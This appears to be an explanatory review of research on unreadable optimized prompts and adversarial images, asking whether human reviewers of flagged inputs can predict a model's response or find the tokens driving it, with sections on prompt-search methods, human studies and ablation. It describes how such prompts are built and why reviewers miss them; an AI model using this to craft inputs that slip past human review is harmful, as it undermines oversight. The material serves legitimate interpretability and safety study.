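# Can human reviewers tell which parts of an unintelligible input are driving a model?

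## The review task and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, respond consistently to some text that people cannot read. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used a search program to look for a substitute for the request "Describe the star formation process." They found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", a run of English fragments with three Cyrillic letters in the middle. Given this string, the open model Vicuna-7B tends to write the kind of answer it writes to the plain request. Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, can react just as predictably to patterns that look meaningless to people. Sometimes a person has to review an input of this kind, usually a flagged prompt, meaning one that an automatic filter has set aside for examination. The reviewer may be unable to tell what the model will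 do with the input or which parts cause that behavior.

How close is the garbled string to the request it replaces? Melamed and colleagues took answers that the model had written to the plain request and compared how probable those answers were after each of the two prompts:

distance = average of [log P(answer | plain request) − log P(answer | substitute)]

This is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when the prompts are interchangeable. The garbled string scores 4.4. With natural logarithms, that means a typical answer is about 80 times less probable after the garbled string than after the plain request, which is a modest gap for a text of many words. The readable question "What leads to the creation of new stars?" scores 16.3, which makes a typical answer about 12 million times less probable.

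Carraz Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, cite this contrast as a sign that something fundamental about language models is still not understood. But the contrast depends on which question one picks. "What is the star formation process?" scores 0.7, much better than the gibberish. So the example shows that an unreadable prompt can work, but not that unreadable prompts work better than readable ones.

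The string is also one of 100 that the team gave to other models. GPT-4 judged that Gemini Pro answered the original request faithfully for 75 of them, GPT-4 itself for 62, and Claude 3 Haiku for 36.

### How a search produces unreadable prompts

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or symbols. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, and warns that the ratio differs in other languages. Capital letters and spaces also affect tokens, so "red" and "Red" can be different tokens. A reviewer who looks at words therefore sees slightly different units from the ones the model processes.

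The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Loyola Marymount University's *Introduction to Large Language Models* writes this as P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁), the probability of the nth token given all those before it. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a three-token output has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, then P(output | prompt) is 0.36. Researchers usually work with the negative logarithm, here about 1.02, which falls towards zero as the output becomes more probable.

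An optimized prompt is a prompt found by a search algorithm to make a model give a chosen output. Some papers call it an "autoprompt", an "evil twin" or a "pseudoprompt". The search starts from random tokens or a sensible first guess and tries to minimize −log P(output | prompt). In each round it estimates which single-token swaps would lower that number, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues fixed the length at ten tokens and ran up to 50 rounds. Their targets were harmless sentence endings that the model had generated for passages from Wikipedia, and they discarded any prompt that failed to reproduce its target exactly. Melamed and colleagues used the same kind of search with a set of 100 answers as the target. For the star-formation string, the search started from "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which was GPT-4's guess at a prompt that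 could have produced the answers.

Nothing in the quantity that the search minimizes concerns the prompt's own readability. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, trace the gibberish to this omission. Their remedy is a second term, so that the search minimizes

−log P(output | prompt) − log P(prompt)

where P(prompt) is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt as a piece of text. Without that term a fluent question and a heap of fragments compete on equal footing, and the fragments have the numbers. Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, which makes about 10⁴⁵ possible strings of ten tokens, and hardly any of them are sentences.

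Their examples, made with a small model trained to answer trivia questions, show the effect clearly. A search without the second term found a string that begins "Bin whose_copy accused Plantae" and ends in "driver", which the model answered with Sebastian Vettel, the racing driver. Their own method, which samples prompts that score well on both terms, produced "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century", and the model gave the same answer. The wording is still odd, but a reviewer could understand it.

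In this kind of search, favoring readable prompts tends to make them match the original less well. When Melamed and colleagues added a fluency penalty to their search, the penalized prompt matched the original better than the unpenalized one in only about 30 of 100 cases. This result reflects the limits of the search more than the limits of readable language, because a swap-by-swap search can easily miss a good readable prompt, as it did with "What is the star formation process?"

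### Other text a reviewer cannot read

Many inputs are unreadable to some reviewers without having been optimized. Examples include a server log, a file in base64 (an encoding that turns data into letters and digits), a fragment of compressed program code and a paragraph in Amharic. Each follows a convention, so a decoder or a person who knows the convention can recover the content, which is the same whichever model receives the text. An optimized prompt generally has no such key, because nobody put a message into it. The search kept whatever tokens raised the probability of the output, so the link between prompt and output depends on the model.

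The line is harder to draw in practice because optimized prompts contain material from all of these sources. For "Calculate 7 times 5.", one search by Melamed and colleagues returned a string containing "Seven", "times" and "fünf". Readers can understand half of the request, or most of it if they know some German. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for strings that models could translate back into a given sentence. Their version of a sentence about a company's rising share price is full of code and typesetting commands, and at a glance it could be mistaken for a corrupted file.

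These strings carry recoverable content. Duan and colleagues wrote short passages about invented entities, so that no model could answer from memory, then garbled them and asked questions in plain English. Models not used in the search answered 80% of the questions correctly from the garbled passages and 98% from the readable ones. When the passages were garbled without a search, by scrambling words and adding symbols, the models answered 54% correctly. On simple arithmetic problems, where picking out a keyword helps less, accuracy was 54% on the garbled versions and 88% on the originals. So an unreadable string may or may not contain a message, and the two kinds can look alike.

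The most extreme case is text with no message and no target output. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turn random numbers into strings of tokens and measure how often a model responds with extremely long or repetitive text. They then focus on the random draws that produce the most extreme responses. They found such responses in all twelve models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nobody put a hidden instruction in these strings for a reviewer to find.

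### Four separate questions

Faced with an unreadable input, a reviewer could be trying to answer any of these:

- Is the input abnormal?
- What will the model do with it?
- Which parts of the input cause that?
- Should anyone do anything about it?

These are separate judgments, not stages of one. A person can succeed at nearly any combination of them and fail at the rest, so doing well at one doesn't mean they are close to doing well at the others.

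Detecting that a prompt is abnormal is different from predicting what a model will do with it. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found that optimized prompts use tokens that are rarer in the training data. They also trained simple classifiers on a model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes a prompt, and these separated optimized from natural prompts with high accuracy. But each optimized prompt and its natural counterpart led to similar outputs. A classifier like this would flag the star-formation string, but the reviewer still wouldn't know that the string had anything to do with stars.

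A reviewer could also read a fluent prompt, find nothing wrong with it, and still have no idea what it does to a model. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for fluent instructions unrelated to the task, built around a persona, a ritual or a tone of voice, and rejected any that contained a word from the task's vocabulary. On Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model, the best of these prompts raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks to 73%, compared with 60% for the usual instruction to reason step by step. Other prompts, about coming first, pushed models towards option A in multiple-choice tests more strongly than the instruction "Always pick the first answer" did.

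Predicting the output and finding its cause are also different skills. Someone who sees "stars" and "cation" in the garbled string may well guess star formation, and can be right about that while being wrong about what the model relied on. The 2023 team's replacement test went against their own natural guess that a few recognizable tokens determine the output and the rest are padding.

The reverse also happens. In the 2025 paper, a small model trained on children's stories receives a 20-odd-word jumble that ends in "puzzle!", and deleting the exclamation mark changes its behaviour far more than deleting any other token. Knowing this, a reviewer has located the most influential part of the prompt and still can't say what story follows. (The jumble stands in for a sentence about Bob showing people a picture he had printed.)

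Whether to act depends on the consequences, and the other three answers don't settle it. The star-formation string is plainly abnormal and has a known effect, but there is no reason to stop anyone from using it. The random strings of Eshra and colleagues contain no request, but an operator who pays for each token of output might well want to cut them off. A harmful request in good English is also a problem, but no test for abnormality will detect it.

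### Driving tokens, faithfulness and plausibility

A driving token is a token whose removal or replacement substantially changes the model's output. For example, Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues report that replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one garbled prompt changes a continuation about the largest city in Arizona into one about the largest city in Canada. The definition doesn't depend on meaning, so a token can drive the output without any visible connection to it, as the exclamation mark did.

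Explanations, including a reviewer's own, can be judged on faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. The 2025 experiments include the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." Deleting the full stop changes the story model's output about twice as much as deleting "Tom", and seven times as much as deleting "played". An explanation that puts the full stop first is faithful on this measure, though few readers would find it convincing. One that highlights "Tom" and "played" is plausible but leaves out the largest influence.

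Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Good results with an explanation also don't prove that it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed what the model had relied on.

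A common way of scoring explanations has the same problem. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the model's highlights with people's. High agreement means that the explanation resembles what a person would have marked. There is some hope that the model also used those parts when the text is ordinary, but less when it is an optimized prompt, because a search produced the prompt without accounting for how people read.

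Researchers cannot yet measure faithfulness directly because the model's process is not open to view. They rely on proxies, such as deleting the supposedly important parts of the input and checking how the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg would stop classing explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful, and would ask instead whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or kind of input. That seems the right standard for manual review, because a reviewer only needs an explanation that still holds when somebody edits the prompt, rather than a complete account of the network.

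### What the reviewer has to hand

How much of this a reviewer can do depends heavily on what they are given. A reviewer who sees only the input can judge whether it looks abnormal, but can only guess at its effect on the model and, from that guess, at which tokens drive the effect.

A reviewer who sees both the input and the output can look for connections between them. The annotators in the study by Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues saw the full prompt and the text it had produced, and marked each token as important or not. This is easier than prediction but riskier, because after a mention of star formation, "cation of stars efect" reads like a clue, and the reader may forget that it didn't before.

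Some reviewers also get attribution scores, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output. With these scores, reviewers don't have to rely on intuition, but the scores are explanations too, and can be as unfaithful as an intuitive guess.

A reviewer has to be able to rerun the model to check which tokens drive its output. Deleting each token of a ten-token prompt in turn takes ten runs and requires no access to the model's internals. Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt can differ, and a careless reviewer will attribute a random change to the deleted token. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues generated their target texts with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. A reviewer who cannot switch the randomness off has to run each version of the prompt several times and compare the sets of outputs.

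## Guessing the model's response from the input alone

The best evidence on how well people can guess a model's response without running it comes from research on images. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune published abstract patterns and patches of colored static that image classifiers labeled with near certainty as familiar things such as bagels and robins. They described such images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but did not test whether people could recognize them.

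In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told 1,800 online participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers. In seven of the eight experiments, participants guessed the machine's answers. The experiments covered five sets of adversarial images, which are images designed to make a classifier go wrong.

### Eight experiments on guessing the label

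The first experiment used 48 of the patterned images and the labels that AlexNet, an influential early classifier, had given them. Participants saw each image above two labels, AlexNet's and a foil (a wrong label drawn at random from those of the other 47 images). They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, against 50% for random guessing, and most participants chose it for 45 of the 48 images.

Zhou and Firestone considered a mundane explanation for this. Someone looking at an orange-yellow blob may prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" because bagels are that color. Their second experiment therefore replaced the random foil with AlexNet's second choice, which for the bagel image was "pretzel". People still tended to prefer AlexNet's first choice on 71% of the images, compared with 94% when the foil was random. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can pick up deeper features than color.

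Next they put all 48 labels on the screen at once. One group had to guess the machine's answer, while another saw the same images and labels but was asked "What is this?" In the first group, AlexNet's label was among the five most popular choices for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by chance. That figure pools the answers of 161 people, so it doesn't show how well any one of them could guess.

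The fourth experiment used the static. Participants saw eight static images together, plus one label with five ordinary photographs of the thing it named, and picked the image that fit best. They did better than chance on all eight. They also improved over the trials, with a correlation of 0.79 between trial number and accuracy. Zhou and Firestone suggest that training might make people better at reading such images, but the evidence is thin. There were only eight trials and no feedback, and the same eight images were on display every time. A participant who had matched the clearer images to earlier labels had fewer plausible ones left for the later labels, and would have improved without getting better at reading the images.

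The other three experiments started from recognizable images. One used 100 handwritten digits, altered so that a classifier misclassified them, and asked participants which digit the classifier had chosen, with the obvious answer ruled out. Another used 22 photographs with a small square of noise in the corner that changed the classifier's label, in one case from a subway train to a "milk can". The attack's inventors had noticed that the noise sometimes looks like a miniature of the target object, which makes this test rather generous. The last used 106 computer-rendered objects with altered surfaces, such as an orange that a classifier labeled a power drill. For both the photographs and the objects, participants chose between the classifier's label and a random alternative.

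### How 88% and 10% can describe the same result

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who did better than chance, which was 88% in the first 48-label test. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the published data to calculate how often participants agreed with the classifier. In the same test, the average participant agreed only 10.12% of the time, against 2.08% for blind guessing. The table gives both measures for all eight experiments.

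| Task | Participants above chance | Mean agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: classifier's label or a random foil | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: classifier's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static: eight images for one label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
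| Altered digits: nine possible answers | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The values in the first column barely vary, while those in the second range from 10% to 74%. The columns differ because the threshold for "above chance" can be very low. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone guessing at random gets one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted every participant with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, plus half of those with exactly one.

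Dujmović and colleagues asked how a group of blindfolded participants would score on this measure. The chance that a blind guesser gets exactly k matches is

P(k) = C(48, k) × (1/48)ᵏ × (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 48. This gives 36.4% of guessers no matches, 37.2% exactly one and 26.4% two or more. Adding half of the 37.2% to the 26.4% gives 45%. So nearly half of a blindfolded group would count as agreeing with the machine.

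The real participants averaged 4.86 matches, well above two, so most of them passed the threshold. If every participant had matched at a rate of exactly 10.12%, the measure would have been about 98%. A person who matches the model on five images counts the same as one who matches it on all 48. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label tests agreed with AlexNet on as many as half of the images.

The peer review published with the paper by Dujmović and colleagues includes a dispute over whether the 88% is misleading. Firestone is named as one of the reviewers, and in the longest set of comments a reviewer defends the 2019 study in the first person. The reviewer argues that if 95% of the people on a diet lose some weight, nobody can call the diet totally ineffective, even if most of them lose only a pound, and that the images likewise can't be totally unrecognizable if nearly everyone beats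 chance. Dujmović and colleagues replied that Nguyen and colleagues had only said it was possible to produce unrecognizable images, and that the 2019 paper had also made stronger claims, including "surprisingly universal agreement" between people and machine.

The dieting argument is sound as far as it goes, and all eight averages remain above chance in the reanalysis. But someone deciding whether to rely on a reviewer also needs to know how far above chance they are. On the patterned images, a typical participant choosing from a list of 48 answers that always included the right one was wrong nine times out of ten.

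The averages also hide large differences between images. A picture labeled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, and participants did well on it. One labeled "computer keyboard" contains rows of rectangles, which helped somewhat. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. When Dujmović and colleagues ranked the labels by how many participants had chosen them, AlexNet's label came ninth on average. The defender of the 2019 study objected that the other 27 images are a majority, and that the figure rises to 41 when participants choose between two labels. Both counts are right, and the difference suggests that the number of images people can "decipher" depends a good deal on the answers they have to choose from.

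In the table, participants who tried to guess the machine's answer scored 10.1%, and those who just said what they saw scored 10.0%, so trying to think like a machine made no measurable difference. People were apparently reporting what each picture looked like to them, and the classifier's answer sometimes matched. A reviewer who works this way needs no knowledge of the model, but has no other way to guess its response when it depends on something people don't notice.

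### What the foils contribute

Suppose a participant really knew the classifier's answer for a certain share of the images and guessed blindly on the rest. With n labels to choose from,

agreement = share known + (1 − share known) / n

On the 48 patterned images, people agreed with the model 74.2% of the time when choosing between two labels and 10.1% of the time when choosing among 48. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, they would have known 48% of the answers in the first case and 8% in the second. The images were the same, so these two figures should match if people were recognizing anything. People probably used color and shape to rule out labels, which helps much more when there is one random alternative than when there are 47.

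Some of the drop may instead be due to haste. The defender of the 2019 study pointed out that participants often answered the 48-label question within a few seconds, too quickly to have read the whole list.

An experiment by Dujmović and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping the number of labels fixed. They showed 200 people ten of the 48 images, each with the classifier's label and three alternatives. Half of the participants got random alternatives, and the other half got alternatives that shared visible features with the image. For example, the similar alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the classifier called "volcano" were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People agreed with the classifier 49.8% of the time with the random alternatives and 28.5% with the similar ones, where chance is 25%. By the formula above, the share of answers that people seemed to know was 33% in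 the first group and 5% in the second. The classifier had been more than 99% confident in its answer with all 1,000 of its labels available.

To explain why the earlier test with second-choice labels hadn't shown this, Dujmović and colleagues argue that when a classifier is over 99% sure of its first choice, its second choice carries little information and needn't be the answer that would tempt a person most. "Pretzel" happens to be a good rival for "bagel", but the method doesn't guarantee a good rival every time.

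Dujmović and colleagues chose the similar foils by eye, so they may have picked the labels that best fit each picture to a human, and other people may then have agreed with them. They accepted this risk and said that the result does not establish what would happen with all 1,000 labels, though it does show that people could not identify one particular category from the picture. In a later experiment, they relied less on their own judgment. They had 20 people write down three labels of their own for each image and used these as a guide when choosing foils. Agreement was then slightly below chance.

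Three of their other results concern the choice of image rather than the choice of foil:

- For the same ten categories, they had 100 people pick the most and the least convincing of five adversarial images. With random foils, new participants scored well above chance on the most convincing images and below chance on the least convincing. The classifier was equally confident about both sets.
- They tried images made to fool a network that reads handwritten digits. With ten possible answers, people agreed with the network on 13.5% of the patterned images and 10.4% of the static ones, where chance is 10%. Part of the small excess came from a habit of answering "0" or "1".
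- They made new static by starting with random pixels and adjusting them until a classifier was more than 99% sure of a chosen label. Participants saw three such images and picked the one that matched the label. They performed at chance, and not a single image scored significantly above it.

The last of these is the strongest evidence against the idea that people can generally read adversarial images. Even the defender of the 2019 study called it the paper's most interesting contribution and agreed that it showed chance performance. The static in the 2019 experiment came from a different procedure, and according to Zhou and Firestone, a close look often reveals a small object near the middle. So two images can look equally like noise, and a classifier can label them equally well, while only one contains anything that helps a person guess the label. A reviewer could not tell in advance which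 kind they were looking at.

### Changes that people can barely see

In some adversarial images, a very faint change to the pixels controls the classifier's response. For example, a picture still plainly shows a cat, but the classifier answers "dog". Researchers have looked for traces of this effect in people, which is slightly different from testing whether people can predict the classifier's response. Still, if the change nudges human perception in the same direction, a reviewer might be able to use that to guess the response.

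Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether altered images could mislead people under conditions that favored the effect. They made the changes using ten classifiers at once, after adding a layer that blurs an image roughly as the eye does, and showed each picture to participants for about a fifteenth of a second. There were 38 participants. In one condition, they had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "dog" and "cat" for an airplane altered towards "dog". They chose the targeted answer more often than chance. But the changes generally didn't fool people who could look for as long as they liked, as a reviewer normally can.

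Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. Their participants saw two copies of the same photograph side by side, each altered towards a different class, and said which looked more like one of the two classes. For example, they might choose which copy of an omelet photograph looked more like a cat. At the weakest setting, no pixel value changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. People's choices at that setting followed the alteration 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a neural network that had not been used to make the alterations.

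The human figure is reliably above 50%, because it comes from nearly 400 people who each judged many pairs, and the effect grew as the alterations became stronger. But it is close to useless for review, because someone who sorted 100 of these pairs would get only about two more right than by guessing at random, and would have to know beforehand which two classes to consider. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute a little of the gap between people and networks to inattention and most of it to real differences between them. For example, the networks had learned from still photographs, and their only task was to classify them.

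The type of network matters too. The same team made alterations with convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patches, and with self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. When participants saw one of each, they more often thought the self-attention version, which tended to follow the edges of objects, resembled the target class. So people may find the next generation of models easier or harder to read than results on the current one suggest.

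### The "knowable noise" conjecture

Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could interpret every adversarial image, and proposed a "knowable noise" conjecture about which ones they could. They predict that an attack will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target when three conditions all hold. The noise has to be visible to a physical sensor such as the eye. The image has to be robust and transferable, meaning that it still works after changes such as rotation and also fools other models. The system under attack has to recognize a wide range of ordinary images as accurately as people do.

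The first condition excludes the best-known adversarial image, a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after a minute change to every pixel. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find a gibbon in it. They attributed this to visual acuity, because such changes are often too small for a monitor to display. On this view, people fail with these images because of the limits of eyes and screens, and the failure is very little evidence about how people and machines recognize objects.

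Dujmović and colleagues gave two reasons why acuity can't be the main explanation. First, the same procedure produced some images that people could match to their labels and others that they could not, and there is no reason to think that only the second group relied on invisible detail. Second, other attacks work by changing an object's color or turning it to an unusual angle, changes that people see but ignore. In the published review, the defender of the 2019 study accepted this reasoning for the patterned images, so the question seems settled for them. He thought that acuity might still explain the result for the new static, where the question remains open.

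The second condition is that the image should fool more than one model. Dujmović and colleagues tested 20 images on which at least nine of ten networks gave the same answer. People chose that answer more often than chance when the foils were random and slightly less often than chance when the foils were similar to the image. These images did "resemble their target" more than they resembled most other things, but not enough for a person to name it.

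A different kind of experiment gives the condition some support. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started with noise and adjusted it until it produced almost the same activity inside a network as a photograph did. When they matched the activity in a late stage of the network, the result often still looked like noise. Participants sorted the images into 16 everyday categories and scored close to chance on the late-stage images, although the network classified these as easily as the original photographs. The same happened with speech sounds. But the images that people found easier to recognize were generally the ones that other networks could recognize too. So if several unrelated models respond to an input in the same way, there is some reason to expect that a person will recognize something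 in it.

These results also suggest that a list of possible answers can help people only when the input contains clues they can use. The list here was fairly easy, with sixteen familiar categories and no deliberate lookalikes, but it barely helped.

### From pictures to prompts

Nobody seems to have published the same test for text, in which people see only an optimized prompt and guess what the model will write. Papers on these prompts do make claims about human readers. Duan and colleagues, for example, say their garbled sentences "appear incomprehensible to humans", much as Nguyen and colleagues described their images before anyone had tested the images on people. The expert annotators in the study by Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues could see the model's output, so their success is weak evidence that people can predict it from the prompt alone.

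The closest experiment on text used invented words. Zhao (2026), in *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters*, had three language models rate thousands of nonsense words for qualities such as size and brightness. English speakers then saw two of the words, such as "brev" and "brov", and answered a question such as "Which sounds bigger?" People agreed with the models 85.3% of the time on 54 pairs that Zhao had selected because the models' ratings were strong and consistent. When Zhao tested every pair of letters, with words drawn at random, agreement was 65.7%, and chance was 50% in both tests.

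So people and language models share some intuitions about meaningless strings. The selected items made the overlap look much larger than it was, as the more convincing adversarial images had. The task was also far easier than a reviewer's, because there were only two options, the words had not been optimized by a search to produce an output, and participants gave their own impressions rather than predicting a model's behavior.

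*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) compared people's choices of which of two sentences they would be more likely to come across with the probabilities that nine models assigned. The researchers used the models to help build some of the sentence pairs, and on some sets of these pairs the preferences of people and models differed significantly. The study only indirectly tests whether people can guess a model's response, because people who agree with a model about which sentence is more probable may still be unable to say what it would write next.

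People may do better with prompts than with pictures, because a reader can see every character of a prompt, so visual acuity hardly matters, and optimized prompts often contain whole words that bear on the output. *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022) gives the example "uccoisegeljaros", a string for image generators made from pieces of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds. The paper describes such strings as triggering no robust associations in humans. But a reader who knows two or three of those languages might associate the string with birds, especially if asked to choose between birds and trucks.

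Reviewers may do worse with language models than with image classifiers, partly because a classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, perhaps 1,000 of them, while a language model can write anything. Optimized prompts also tend to fail the robustness part of the "knowable noise" conjecture. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) found that altering a few tokens or leaving out punctuation could disrupt them in up to 97% of cases. When a prompt depends that heavily on its exact wording, a reader's general impression of it may have little to do with why it works. Some optimized prompts, including the star-formation string and its companions, do transfer to other models, so they would meet the transfer half of the condition but fail the robustness half.

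The experiments on foils suggest how a test on text could go wrong. A trivia model answered the garbled string ending in "driver" with Sebastian Vettel. If people had to choose between Vettel and the capital of Peru, nearly all of them would presumably choose Vettel, and a researcher could report that humans can decipher optimized prompts. If the choices were Vettel, Lewis Hamilton, Michael Schumacher and Ayrton Senna, people would probably do little better than chance, because "driver" fits all four. Both tests would be fair, but they would measure different things. Together they would show that readers can identify the topic but not the answer.

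Some reviewers only need to identify a prompt's topic, such as whether it concerns racing or explosives. Their task resembles the one with random foils, where people did fairly well. Predicting whether the model will explain how explosives work, refuse, or give a history of mining means choosing among answers that share the same surface features. That task is much closer to the case of the volcano and the table lamp, where agreement was 28.5% against a chance level of 25%.

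Most of the time, a reviewer has no list of possible answers. Zhou and Firestone thought it unlikely that people could easily name the target of an adversarial image without some idea of the options. They pointed out that real situations sometimes narrow the options, as when a tampered speed-limit sign can only be mistaken for a few other signs. An automatic filter can also narrow the options by labeling each prompt it flags with a category, such as malware or self-harm. But the machine's actual answer was among the choices in all eight of their experiments, whereas a filter can attach the wrong category. A reviewer who starts from that category may then find a plausible reading of the prompt that is unrelated to what the model will do.

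## Finding the driving tokens by deletion and replacement

Someone who cannot predict a model's response to an input can still learn which parts matter by editing the input and running the model again. This method, called ablation, requires no understanding of the prompt, so a short program can do most of the editing and rerunning. The result depends heavily on what the tester removes, what replaces it, and how much the output must change to count as different.

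### How the edits work

The simplest method is leave-one-out. The tester runs the model on the whole input, runs it again with one token missing, and compares how probable the original output is in the two runs. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, give the formula as

importance of token i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without token i)

where x is the input, y is the model's original output and f is the probability that the model gives to y. If y has a probability of 0.8 with the token and 0.3 without it, the token scores 0.5. A score near zero means that deleting the token made little difference, and a negative score means that the output became more probable without it.

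Greedy pruning deletes tokens for good and shows how little of the prompt is enough. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues did it as follows:

1. Delete each token in turn and run the model on every shortened prompt.
2. Keep a shortened prompt that still produces exactly the original output, choosing at random if there are several.
3. Start again from the shorter prompt, and stop when every further deletion changes the output or only one token is left.

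A ten-token prompt needs at most 54 runs. The number grows with the square of the prompt's length, so it makes sense to delete from long prompts in chunks. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) does this with delta debugging, a procedure programmers use to cut a crashing input down to the part that causes the crash. It splits the prompt in two and tests whether either half still produces the output. If neither does, it tries dropping one piece at a time, and if that fails too, it cuts the prompt into smaller pieces and repeats. The final prompt is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any single remaining piece would lose the output. A shorter prompt may still exist, because removing two pieces together sometimes works when removing either one alone does not.

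Replacement keeps the length of the prompt fixed. The tester swaps one token for each of many alternatives and records which ones leave the output unchanged. These alternatives form the token's equivalent set. The smaller the set, the more the output depends on that particular token. Shuffling keeps every token and changes only the order, which shows whether the order affects the output.

### Prunable tokens, fillers and key tokens

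Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues pruned, replaced and shuffled tokens in 208 ten-token prompts that they had optimized for Pythia-6.9B, an open model. Pruning shortened 73.2% of the prompts. Those prompts lost 2.6 tokens on average, so about a fifth of all the tokens were prunable. Most of these tokens were probably there because the search had to produce exactly ten, even when fewer would have worked. Digits, punctuation, bits of code and other non-linguistic material made up 46.6% of the pruned tokens but 24.1% of those that remained.

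Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) had earlier found some evidence of the same thing in *Unnatural language processing*. Two small models spread their attention over fewer tokens in machine-generated prompts than in human ones, and the paper suggested that only some of the slots carried meaningful information. The difference was small, though, and attention is weaker evidence than deletion because a model can attend to a token that has no effect on its output.

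For the replacement test, Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues tried the 10,000 most frequent tokens from Pythia's training data in every position of the pruned prompts. They found at least one equivalent for 76.4% of the prompt tokens. The mean number of equivalents (302.8) was far higher than the median (15) because most tokens had few equivalents and a minority had hundreds or thousands.

That minority are the fillers, whose equivalents are mostly digits, word fragments and pieces of names with no particular relation to the token they replace. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues suspect that some slots require a number or a surname but not a specific one, so 5, 10 and 18 work equally well, as do Moore, Brown and Smith. Deleting a filler changes the output, whereas deleting a prunable token does not. Tokens with small equivalent sets are key tokens, and their equivalents tend to be related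 to them in meaning. "Irish" can replace "Ireland" in one prompt, and "Iran" can replace "Tehran" in another. The relation is often loose, as when "meeting" or "leaving" can replace "forming".

| Type of token | Effect of deleting it | Effect of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Prunable | Output stays the same | Not tested, because pruning came first |
| Filler | Output changes | Many unrelated tokens keep the output the same |
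| Key token | Output changes | Only a few tokens, usually related ones, keep the output the same |
| Last token | Output almost always changes | Almost no replacement keeps the output the same |

The last token has its own row because it behaved differently from the rest. Pruning almost never removed it, and replacing it nearly always ruined the prompt's effect. It is also often the easiest token to understand, because it leads naturally into the output. Most neighboring pairs of tokens inside the optimized prompts never occur in the training data, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the output's first token is about as common there as a typical pair in ordinary text.

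For example, Pythia continues the prompt "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides" with "to sell it to pay off her debts." When "()" replaces "creditors", the continuation no longer mentions the debts or the painting, and Anne takes a break from work and goes for a walk. When "Im" replaces "Anne", the painting is still sold, but to a wealthy collector. So "creditors" is a driving token on any reasonable definition. Whether "Anne" is one depends on whether the tester cares about the sale or the reason for it.

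Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues graded each change in output with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1. They classed a replacement as having a strong effect if the new output scored below 0.2 against the old one. An output that changed from "the establishment of a police force" to "the appointment of a police magistrate" scored 0.19, so it counts as a strong effect. But a reviewer who wanted to know whether the prompt was about policing would say that nothing important had changed. The experiments therefore show which tokens determine the output's wording, and they probably overstate how many determine its subject.

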